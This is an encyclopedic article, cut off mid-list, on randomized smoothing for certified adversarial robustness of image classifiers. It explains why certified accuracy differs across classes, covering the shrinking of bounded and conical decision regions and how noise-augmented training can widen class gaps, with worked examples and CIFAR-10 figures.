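# Class and subgroup disparities in certified robustness under randomized smoothing

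## Randomized smoothing and certified accuracy (2019)

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. A neural network classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. The size of the majority determines a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the prediction. Researchers usually measure the method's performance by the share of test images it classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds up to a given distance.

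That share is an average over the test set, and it can differ widely between groups of images. The same model may give a large guarantee for most pictures of cars and none for most pictures of cats. In pictures of people, similar gaps can appear between age groups, sexes or ethnic groups. Research on these gaps began in 2020, a year after the method took the form described here.

### Adversarial perturbations

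Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it. They measured this change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy stressed that these perturbations are small but deliberately worst-case, and that networks often give the wrong answer with high confidence.

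Random noise does far less damage to a classifier's accuracy than an adversarial perturbation. When Szegedy and colleagues added enough random noise to make handwritten digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Randomized smoothing converts a network's tolerance of random noise into protection against small adversarial changes.

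Many earlier defenses were heuristic, including the common method of adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. Such defenses may hold against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction. Until 2018, no certified defense worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) built one that did by adding noise and borrowing their proof from the mathematics of data privacy. Their guarantee was loose, meaning that the classifier was always more robust than they could prove.

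### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. They begin with any classifier f, the base classifier, which is normally an ordinary neural network. From it they build a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

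The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f chooses most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the image x. The noise level σ is the same for every image.

Suppose that f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem then states that g gives the same answer for every image within L2 distance

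R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The argument is simplest with two classes. An attacker shifts the image by δ, which shifts the center of the noise distribution by the same amount. The base classifier f is known only to return the top class with probability at least p under noise around the original image. Among all classifiers consistent with that fact, Cohen and colleagues find the one least likely to return the top class under noise around the shifted image. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ. Around the shifted image, it returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

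A base classifier can have this flat decision boundary, so no one can prove a larger radius from p alone. The result holds for any network architecture and training method. The certificate remains the standard one for Gaussian noise, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) builds on it.

### Certifying one image

For a real network nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure runs as follows for an image x:

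1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies of x (they used 100) and take the most common answer as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw a much larger fresh sample (they used 100,000) and count how often the guessed class comes up. Reusing the first sample would bias the count in favor of the guess.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of that class. They used the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method for proportions, with a failure rate α of 0.001.
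4. If p is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The formula for the radius in the last step is simpler than the one in the theorem because the procedure sets p_B to 1 − p, as if all the remaining votes went to one other class.

In an example with a picture of a cat and a noise level of 0.5, the classifier labels most of the first 100 noisy copies "cat", so "cat" is the guess. It then labels about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies in the second sample "cat", an observed share of 0.903, which gives a lower bound p of 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one value by about 163 of its 255 levels, or a hundred values by about 16 levels each. The smoothed classifier will still answer "cat" after any change within the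 radius, unless there was a sampling error, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The guarantee covers only the prediction's stability, not its correctness. If 90.3% of the noisy copies had been classified as "dog", the procedure would have certified that wrong answer with the same radius of 0.64.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Adding samples raises the cap very slowly. Certifying large radii therefore requires a higher σ, which makes the images harder to recognize.

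The procedure can abstain because the vote is nearly tied between two classes, in which case there is little to certify, or because the votes are scattered across several classes. For example, if 45% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat" and no other class gets more than 20%, the theorem would support a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure abstains because "cat" has no majority. Cohen and colleagues accepted this loss because they observed that the votes outside the top class usually go to one runner-up. A class that noise confuses with several others would lose more certifications this way.

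"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" also gives a procedure that takes less compute and returns a prediction without a radius. It abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead of the second. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images the smoothed classifier would have misclassified.

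### Training on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images tends to do poorly on the noisy copies used in the vote. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every noisy copy lies far from the original image, and at moderate noise levels the distributions of noisy and clean images barely overlap. Cohen and colleagues therefore followed Lecuyer and colleagues in using noise-augmented training. They added fresh Gaussian noise to a training image each time it was used, kept its label, and trained with the usual cross-entropy loss.

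Their justification starts from the probability that the base classifier labels noisy copies of an image correctly, which smoothing depends on. They sum the logarithm of this probability over all training images. After replacing the network's hard choice of a class with its softmax scores, they use Jensen's inequality to show that the ordinary loss on noisy images gives a lower bound on that sum, which training raises. The sum has no separate term for any class.

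The standard recipe uses the same σ for the training noise and the voting noise. When Cohen and colleagues held the voting noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise, certified accuracy fell with any mismatch, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much. Training without noise is much worse. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares training with and without noise on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, for Laplace noise and a different distance, the sum of absolute pixel changes. At a radius of 0.5, the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues covers 55.7% of images with noise training and 10.6% without it, which is about what random guessing would score.

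A newer alternative removes noise from the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) puts a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, in front of an existing ImageNet classifier. The denoiser introduces errors of its own, so *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) returns to training the classifier, to make it robust to those errors.

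### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A wrong answer counts as a failure however large its radius, and so does an abstention. At r = 0 the measure is the plain accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Plotted against r, it gives a curve that can only fall. Cohen and colleagues obtained these values on CIFAR-10, in percent:

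| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap. Noise increases down the table, which enlarges the certified radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Many papers summarize the whole certified accuracy curve with the average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve and counts each misclassified image as zero.

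Class-wise certified accuracy for class k is the fraction of test images of class k that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Overall certified accuracy is the average of the class-wise figures, weighted by class size. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each class, so the 43% in the table at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5 is the simple mean of ten class-wise figures. That mean could come from all ten classes being at 43%, or from five being at 86% and five at zero.

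Worst-class certified accuracy is the lowest class-wise certified accuracy at a given radius r. The worst class can change with r, because the accuracy curves of two classes may cross. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, reported the lowest and highest class-wise accuracy of smoothed classifiers without a radius requirement. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, reported both overall and worst-class certified accuracy at each radius. For a model from the 2019 work, at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, they found 41.4% overall and 14% (seven of fifty images) in the worst class.

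Certified accuracy can also be measured for subgroups defined by something other than the label, such as sex or ethnicity. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) defined a group's score as the share of its images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius above a threshold τ. Their formula works for any division of the data, including by class. They also defined robustness bias, a gap measure that compares a group with everyone else using only correctly classified images. If a model classifies half of a group's images correctly, all with radii above τ, the group scores 50% on the first measure but 100% when only correctly classified images are counted.

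### Why the guarantee does not equalize classes

The theorem uses one image and the votes on its noisy copies, without the true label or any other image. Two classes will have similar radii only if the base classifier recognizes their noisy images about equally well, which the certification procedure does not ensure. Mohapatra and colleagues later proved that smoothing can even shrink the region of images that a class occupies.

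Under the formula, the radius also grows faster as p approaches 1. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.60 to 0.69 adds about 0.12 to the radius, while the same nine-point rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.52. A class that is already easy to recognize under noise therefore gains far more radius from the same small improvement in p than a difficult class does.

A short certified radius is limited evidence that a prediction is fragile, because the radius is only a lower bound on the distance at which the prediction can change. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed prediction never changes, yet the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero. The gap in certified accuracy between two classes may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in their actual resistance to attack.

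The 2019 experiments gave one curve for the whole test set at each noise level. That was enough to compare the new bound with earlier ones, compare smoothing with other certified defenses, and show the trade-off that σ controls, which were the experiments' aims. Computing time also limited the analysis. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card, so Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth validation image, 500 in all. At least half of the 1,000 classes therefore had no image in the sample, which ruled out a curve for each class.

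The argument about computing time does not apply to CIFAR-10, where they certified the full test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 per class, at 15 seconds each. Sorting the same radii by true label would have given a curve for each of the ten classes without running the network again.

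## How smoothing shrinks the regions of some classes (2020 to 2021)

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into decision regions, one for each class. The "cat" region contains every image the classifier labels a cat, and it may consist of several separate pieces. Smoothing changes these regions by giving each point the most common label among its noisy neighbors. In a paper released in March 2020 and presented at the AISTATS conference in 2021, Mohapatra and colleagues proved that smoothing shrinks regions that are closed on all sides or narrow to a tip, which lose space to the classes around them. If a class's whole region is too small, the smoothed classifier never predicts that class.

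They called this the shrinking phenomenon. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) lists it among the negative results on randomized smoothing. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020), which came out the same month, studied how smoothing limits the set of classifiers one can obtain.

The shrinking theorems apply to a fixed base classifier when only the noise level σ varies. In practice, researchers usually retrain the classifier for each σ, which changes its regions before smoothing begins.

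### A class on an interval

The effect already appears when the input is a single number. Suppose the base classifier assigns class 1 to every number from −a to a and class 2 to all others. At an input x, the share of noisy copies that fall in class 1 is

P(x) = Φ((a − x)/σ) − Φ((−a − x)/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The smoothed classifier returns class 1 wherever this share exceeds one half.

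At the edge x = a, half of the noisy samples land to the right of the interval, and some of the others land beyond its left end. Class 1 therefore gets less than half of the votes at this edge and loses the points there at every noise level.

Class 1 does best at the center, where its share is 2Φ(a/σ) − 1. That falls to one half when σ reaches a/0.674, or about 1.48a. Beyond this value the smoothed classifier never returns class 1 for any input, although the base classifier still does. For a = 1 the numbers are:

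| Noise level σ | Class 1's share of votes at the center | Smoothed region of class 1 | Certified radius at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 0.999 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.954 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.683 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | 0.525 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | none |

At σ = 1, class 1 has lost only 7% of its interval, but the certified radius at its center is less than half the distance to the edge. Certified accuracy can therefore fall substantially before plain accuracy drops noticeably. Class 2 gains the region that class 1 loses, so overall accuracy may barely change if most inputs belong to class 2.

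A class that occupies everything above a single cut-off does not shrink, because noise is equally likely to move a point at the cut-off to either side. The same is true of a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, note that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged.

### Balls in many dimensions

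With two classes, the argument about the edge of the interval also applies to every bounded region that is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the boundary has a flat plane through it with the whole region on one side. Noise added to that point lands on the region's side half of the time, but some of that noise falls outside the region, so the region gets less than half of the votes.

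The theorem of Mohapatra and colleagues also covers regions that are not convex. They consider a class whose entire region, in one piece or several, fits inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions, where d is at least 2. With c classes, the most frequent answer must have at least a 1/c share of the votes, so they treat every point where the class reaches that share as still belonging to it. This can only overstate what survives. They count the region as smaller if the smallest ball around the surviving points has a radius below R, and they prove that

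- the region shrinks if σ > R√c / √(2(d − 1)), and
- the region vanishes if σ > R√c / √d.

The proof of the vanishing result has four steps:

1. Enlarging a region can only add to its votes. Whatever survives of the region therefore lies inside whatever survives of the ball around it, and it is enough to study the ball.
2. A ball gets its highest share of votes at its center. If the class loses the center, it loses everything.
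3. The share at the center is the probability that the noise is shorter than R. The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d.
4. A chi-square variable falls below d/c with probability less than 1/c. Roughly, its density rises over most of the stretch from 0 to d, so the first c-th of that stretch contains less than a c-th of the probability. Setting R²/σ² equal to d/c gives the bound.

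The shrinking result follows from the same reasoning, applied to a point on the surface of the ball. For the noisy point to land inside the ball, the noise must point inward, which happens half the time, and its remaining d − 1 components must have a combined length less than R.

Dimension matters because noise accumulates over coordinates. In d dimensions, each coordinate moves by about σ, but the total length of the noise is close to σ√d and hardly varies when d is large. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. At σ = 0.25, nearly all noisy copies lie about 13.9 from the original. A ball of radius 13.5 around the image contains about 2% of them, and a ball of radius 14.3 contains about 99%. A ball-shaped class therefore contains a majority of the noisy copies of its center only if its radius exceeds about 13.9, or σ√d in general.

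The theorem gives a more conservative bound than this calculation. At σ = 0.25, it guarantees that a ball's region disappears only if the ball's radius is below 9.8 with two classes, or below 4.4 with ten. Most of the gap for ten classes comes from step 4. In the exact calculation, lowering the required share from one half to one tenth reduces the critical radius only from 13.9 to 13.6. Mohapatra and colleagues also computed exact values for two classes and a ball of radius 1. The region vanished at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty, compared with the theorem's values of 0.816 and 0.2.

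In high dimensions, smoothing shrinks a ball of radius R to a radius of roughly
√(R² − σ²d) until it vanishes. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, a ball of radius 14 shrinks to a radius of 12.9 at σ = 0.1, 8.6 at σ = 0.2 and 2.0 at σ = 0.25, and vanishes just above σ = 0.25. A class whose region has this shape could look almost unaffected at one common noise setting and have no region left at the next.

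### Cones

Many regions extend to infinity in some direction, so no ball contains them. Mohapatra and colleagues call such a region semi-bounded if it lies entirely on one side of some plane. Smoothing never makes a semi-bounded region vanish, but it can make the region reach less far in the direction in which it is bounded, and they then say the region has shrunk.

Their theorem applies to a semi-bounded region that fits inside a cone with half-angle θ, the angle between the axis and the side. If

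tan θ < √((d − 1) / (2c · ln(c − 1))),

the region shrinks once σ is large enough. The necessary σ increases with the distance between the tip of the cone and the tip of the region inside it. For ten classes of CIFAR-10 images the condition allows half-angles up to 83.2°, and for ImageNet up to 75.2°. A half-angle of 90° would be a flat boundary, so the condition covers cones that are very wide. With two classes, ln(c − 1) is zero and every cone narrower than a half-space qualifies.

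When the region is a cone, smoothing moves its tip inward by a distance proportional to σ. Scaling a cone about its tip leaves it unchanged, so doubling σ doubles that distance. At any given depth, the class gets its largest share of votes on the cone's axis, so the proof only needs to consider points on that line.

Almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the cone's axis, and it moves a point about σ√(d − 1) away from the axis. The class keeps its majority only where the cone's radius is at least that large, so the tip of its region retreats by about σ√(d − 1)/tan θ. For CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, this distance is 13.9 for a half-angle θ of 45°, 2.4 for 80° and 0.24 for 89°. The proved lower bound for 45° and two classes is 4.9. Smoothing therefore assigns images near the tip of a narrow cone to the surrounding class, but it barely moves an almost flat boundary.

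Súkeník and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small neural network and two-dimensional data. One class filled a very narrow sector of a disk and the other filled the rest. The narrow class's region shrank visibly from σ = 1 and was almost gone at σ = 4. They then built versions with up to 400 dimensions in which one class lay in a narrow cone, a shape they chose because it would shrink quickly. They again trained without noise. Accuracy under ordinary smoothing fell from 94% in two dimensions to 62% in 400, but they also raised σ from 0.5 to 2 over the same range, so dimension alone does not account for the drop.

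### Certified radii in a shrinking region

A larger σ normally permits larger certified radii, but in a bounded region the radius shrinks once σ is too large. For example, consider a class that occupies a ball of radius 14 in the space of CIFAR-10 images, with the center certified using 100,000 noisy copies. At σ = 0.2, nearly every copy stays inside the ball, and the certified radius is 0.76, the most that this sample size allows at that σ. At σ = 0.24, the radius is about 0.9. At σ = 0.25, the class still gets 79% of the votes, but the radius drops to 0.20, and it reaches zero at a slightly larger σ.

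Mohapatra and colleagues plotted the same rise and fall in certified radius as σ grows for balls in different dimensions, and found lower peaks in higher dimensions. The radius rises because sampling or numerical precision caps the estimated vote. With exact probabilities, the radius at the center of a ball would only fall as σ grows.

For a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions, the best choice of σ gave a certified radius of up to 84% of the distance to the cone's side when the half-angle was 80°, but at most 49% when it was 10°. In narrower cones, the radius fell to zero at a smaller σ.

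These radii understate how robust the shrunken class is. For the ball at σ = 0.25, the smoothed boundary is about 2.0 away from the center, ten times the certified radius, because the certificate must hold even if the boundary is flat, and this one is curved. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, proved a similar result for cone-shaped boundaries and noise spread evenly over a ball. The more sharply the boundary bends, the further the certificate falls short of the true robustness, and for the sharpest bends the shortfall approaches its maximum as the dimension grows. Part of a gap in certified accuracy between two classes may therefore arise because the certificate doesn't account for curvature.

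With more than two classes, a class can also lose certificates at points where it still receives the most votes. Súkeník and colleagues split the results of Cohen and colleagues into abstentions and wrong answers. As σ increased from 0.12 to 1, abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29% of images, while wrong answers rose from 14.8% to 23.8%. Most of the lost accuracy in these noise-trained models therefore came from images on which no class had a certifiable majority.

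### How far real regions resemble balls and cones

The theorems are correct for the shapes they describe, but they don't show whether any class of a real network has such a shape. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that bounded regions are relevant because all valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A class whose region stays within that ball would lose all its certificates by σ = 0.708, in any dimension. The exact calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a lower limit of about 0.5.

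Networks trained on noisy images behave differently. The CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues still classify 47% of images correctly at σ = 1, and similar models of Mohapatra and colleagues still classify about a fifth of the images in their worst class correctly. Noisy copies at σ = 1 are about 55 away from the original, while all valid images fit in a ball of radius 27.7. The class regions of these networks must therefore extend far outside the set of valid images, as expected, since training included labeled noisy images from there.

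Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that, for common activation functions, every connected piece of every decision region is unbounded if no layer has more units than the input has coordinates. Typical image classifiers are too wide for this result to apply. For example, a convolutional layer with 16 channels over a CIFAR-10 image has 16,384 units for 3,072 inputs. Smoothing can also shrink an unbounded region if it narrows to a tip, as a cone does.

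Other researchers measured the curvature of the boundary near actual images, which determines the effect of a small amount of noise. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) explains that smoothing brings the boundary closer to an image where the region is convex and moves it away where the region is concave. For small σ, the shift is about σ²/2 times the sum of the boundary's curvatures in all directions. The shift can therefore matter even when the curvature in any single direction is negligible, if the boundary curves the same way in thousands of directions.

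According to *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in very few, with a bias toward negative curvature. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined boundary points around 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. At every point the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, whereas the surface of a ball curves the same way in every direction. In ordinarily trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image, so a little noise would enlarge the region near these images. Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter, which should weaken any shrinking or enlargement.

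These measurements were taken very close to the image. In the ordinarily trained network, Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary in 50 perpendicular directions, and the changes needed to reach it were too small to see. Noise at σ = 0.25 moves an image a distance of 13.9 and is plainly visible. Curvature at the nearest boundary may have little to do with which class the network predicts that far out.

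The effect of smoothing on a region depends on the directions in which the region is bounded, as well as on its curvature. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found directions in which moving an image either way took it out of its class, and flat directions in which even large changes did not affect the network. Such a region resembles a slab or a cylinder more than a ball. If it is bounded in only k directions, noise in the other directions is harmless, and the critical radius is about σ√k instead of σ√d. At σ = 0.25 and k = 50, this is 1.8 instead of 13.9. For a slab bounded in a single direction, the critical half-width is 0.17. Calculating the radius from the number of pixels may therefore greatly overestimate how large a class's region needs to be.

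There is less evidence about the shape of whole regions. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that cats fare badly under smoothing because they lie mostly in bounded, convex regions, and that ships fare better because their regions have the opposite shape. Neither they nor Mohapatra and colleagues measured the shape of those regions. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) tested straight lines between correctly classified images of ships and found that 89% stayed entirely inside the "ship" region. By that test, the region looks closer to convex than to the opposite. However, lines between real images cross only a tiny part of the space, and random noise almost never points along them.

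In a convex region, a straight path from an image never returns after leaving the region, so the share of votes can only fall as the noise spreads further. Ettedgui and colleagues tested this by slightly increasing the noise for three CIFAR-10 networks, and found that the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. A real rise would rule out a convex region around that image. But if the true shares hardly changed, sampling error alone would make about half of the estimates rise, so the result is weaker evidence against convexity than it appears.

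The most direct test is to smooth a network trained without noise, which keeps the base classifier fixed as the theorems require. When Mohapatra and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes fell to zero accuracy while one class reached 98%. This is consistent with a remark by Súkeník and colleagues that, under very heavy noise, the smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest volume everywhere. However, it does not show that the classes with zero accuracy had compact regions around their images. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies lie at a distance of almost 28 from the original, where the network had no training examples. One class may have filled that part of the space by accident, whatever the shape of the other classes' regions near the data.

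## Why training on noise can widen the gaps (2020 to 2023)

Researchers rarely smooth a classifier trained only on clean images, because it would fail on most classes. Instead, they use noise-augmented training, which *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes as the most common training strategy for randomized smoothing. The practice has also spread beyond images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to detect attacks on computer networks, using one clean copy and two noisy copies of each training example so that the smoothed classifier abstains less often.

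The second main result of Mohapatra and colleagues is that this training only partly repairs the uneven damage that smoothing does to different classes. On CIFAR-10, noise-augmented training makes the gap between the best and the worst class much smaller than it is with smoothing alone, but the gap still widens as σ increases. They attribute this to a mismatch between the objectives of training and voting.

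### Noisy copies and majority votes

Suppose f returns a probability for each class, y is the true class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to y. The loss of the smoothed classifier and the loss that noise training minimizes are

L_vote = average over images of ℓ( E[f(x + ε)], y )

L_train = average over images of E[ ℓ( f(x + ε), y ) ].

L_vote averages the network's outputs over the noise and then scores the average, while L_train scores the output for each noisy copy and then averages the scores. By Jensen's inequality, L_train is an upper bound on L_vote, although Mohapatra and colleagues call it a lower bound. Lowering L_train therefore limits how large L_vote can be, but the network that minimizes one need not minimize the other.

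For example, suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on half of an image's noisy copies and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, so L_vote is 0.69, while L_train is 1.20. Training penalizes differences between the predictions on the copies even when the averaged prediction is acceptable.

The mismatch is greater for the hard votes that certification uses, because an image counts as correct once the true class has a majority, and further votes only increase the radius. For example, there could be two classes of equal size and two networks. The first network correctly classifies 70% of the noisy copies of each class 1 image and 52% of those of each class 2 image. Its accuracy on noisy copies is 61%, and after voting it gets every image right. For the second network, the shares are 95% and 45%. Its accuracy on noisy copies is higher, at 70%, but after voting it gets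 every class 2 image wrong.

Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that one could improve on noise training, perhaps by training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius. That would remove much of the mismatch, but certified accuracy is still an average over images, so a gain in one class could offset a loss in another. The same holds for newer methods that remove the noise before classifying the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors, which gives more weight to difficult noise but not to difficult classes. This training raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

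### Two overlapping classes

An example with a single number as input shows how the mismatch can favor one class. Two equally common classes both have normal distributions centered at zero. The narrow class has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class has a standard deviation of 2.

The best classifier for clean inputs picks the class with the higher density at x. If the variances are v₁ for the narrow class and v₂ for the wide one, the densities are equal where

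x² = ln(v₂/v₁) / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂).

For variances of 0.25 and 4, this gives x = ±0.86. The classifier assigns everything between these points to the narrow class and the rest to the wide class. It correctly classifies 91% of the narrow class and 67% of the wide class, a gap of 25 points.

Smoothing this classifier at σ = 1 shrinks the narrow class's region to ±0.71, as expected for a bounded region. Accuracy becomes 85% for the narrow class and 72% for the wide one. Smoothing alone halves the gap here, to 13 points, because the class that loses space had the higher accuracy. In other data, the class that loses space may already have the lower accuracy, and smoothing then widens the gap.

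Noise training changes the base classifier before the vote. Adding noise with σ = 1 adds 1 to both variances, which become 1.25 and 5. The wide class was four times as wide as the narrow one and is now only twice as wide, so the two overlap more. By the same formula, the best boundary for noisy inputs is ±1.52, which enlarges the region assigned to the narrow class. The vote then removes only 0.003 from each side of that region. The narrow class ends up with 99.8% accuracy and the wide class with 45%.

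The gap grew from 25 points to 55, while mean accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%. Reporting only the mean would show a moderate loss of accuracy in exchange for robustness and hide that the classifier mislabels more than half of the examples in one class.

An input at 1.2 illustrates the problem. The wide class is 3.7 times as likely as the narrow one if 1.2 is a clean measurement, but the narrow class is 1.3 times as likely as the wide one if it is a noisy measurement, because noise has moved many of the narrow class's members outward from near zero. Training on noise teaches the network the correct answer for noisy measurements, which here is the narrow class. But the smoothed classifier receives a clean 1.2 and adds the noise itself, so the correct answer is still the wide class.

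When training and voting use the same noise level, the gap grows from 30 points at σ = 0.25 to 39 at σ = 0.5 and 76 at σ = 2. At high noise levels the boundary lies close to ±σ, so as σ increases, more of the wide class is misclassified as the narrow class.

### The confusion matrix under noise

A confusion matrix under noise shows where the noisy copies of each class go. Each row is a true class and each column is an answer of the base classifier. For the two classes above, at σ = 1, the matrices before and after noise training are as follows, in percent of noisy copies:

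| True class | Clean training: "narrow" | Clean training: "wide" | Noise training: "narrow" | Noise training: "wide" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 56 | 44 | 83 | 17 |
| Wide | 30 | 70 | 50 | 50 |

The rows show how often noisy copies of each class are still classified correctly, and the columns show which class the misclassified copies are assigned to. The classifier labels 43% of all noisy copies "narrow" after clean training and 66% after noise training, although only half of the copies belong to that class. The share of the wide class's copies labeled "narrow" rises from 30% to half.

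The matrix also shows that the objectives conflict. Noise training raises the share of correctly classified noisy copies from 63% to 66%, the most any classifier can achieve on this task, but it lowers the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean inputs from 78% to 72%.

Voting can widen a gap that looks modest in the matrix. After noise training, the two classes differ by 33 points in accuracy on noisy copies but by 55 points after voting. For almost every member of the narrow class, most noisy copies are classified correctly, so voting raises that class's accuracy from 83% to nearly 100%, while the wide class gains nothing.

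With more classes, the matrix shows whether a class loses most of its copies to one neighbor or a few to each of many classes, which class-wise accuracy does not show. A column that sums to far more than 100% identifies a class that absorbs inputs from others. Researchers later added a penalty on such confusion to the training loss.

The matrix averages over the images of a class, so it does not determine how many of them the smoothed classifier gets right. If the diagonal entry for a class is 60%, every image may have 60% correct votes, in which case all are correct and have a small radius, or six images in ten may have nearly all votes correct and the rest none. In the matrix for clean training above, the narrow class has a lower diagonal entry than the wide class (56% against 70%) but a higher accuracy after smoothing (85% against 72%). The diagonal entries agree better with certified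 accuracy, because the narrow class wins most of its votes by small margins. At a radius of 0.5, none of the narrow class and 51% of the wide class would be certified, assuming exact vote shares.

There is some evidence that noise training blurs classes in real networks too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* presents a faster certification method that gives somewhat lower certified accuracy on noise-trained networks. The paper attributes this drop to class scores being closer together and more variable after noise training, but the drop is only indirect evidence of that.

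### Split classes and isolated examples

Mohapatra and colleagues proved a similar result for a different arrangement, in which one class forms a single cluster at zero and the other has its main cluster nearby on the left and a small cluster far away on the right. They assume that training on noisy samples finds the best possible classifier for those samples, and then apply the vote to that classifier.

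They show that the region of the single-cluster class grows in proportion to σ² if the small cluster is far enough away. This condition means that the mean of the split class lies to the right of zero, although most of its members lie to the left. Heavy noise blurs the clusters until little besides the mean of each class can be distinguished. The trained classifier then assigns the right side to the split class and the left side, including the split class's own main cluster, to the other class.

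The following numbers illustrate the result. Suppose 80% of the split class lies exactly at −0.1 and 20% at 0.9, the single-cluster class lies at 0, and σ is 0.5 in training and voting:

- An ordinary classifier with boundaries halfway between the clusters gets everything right.
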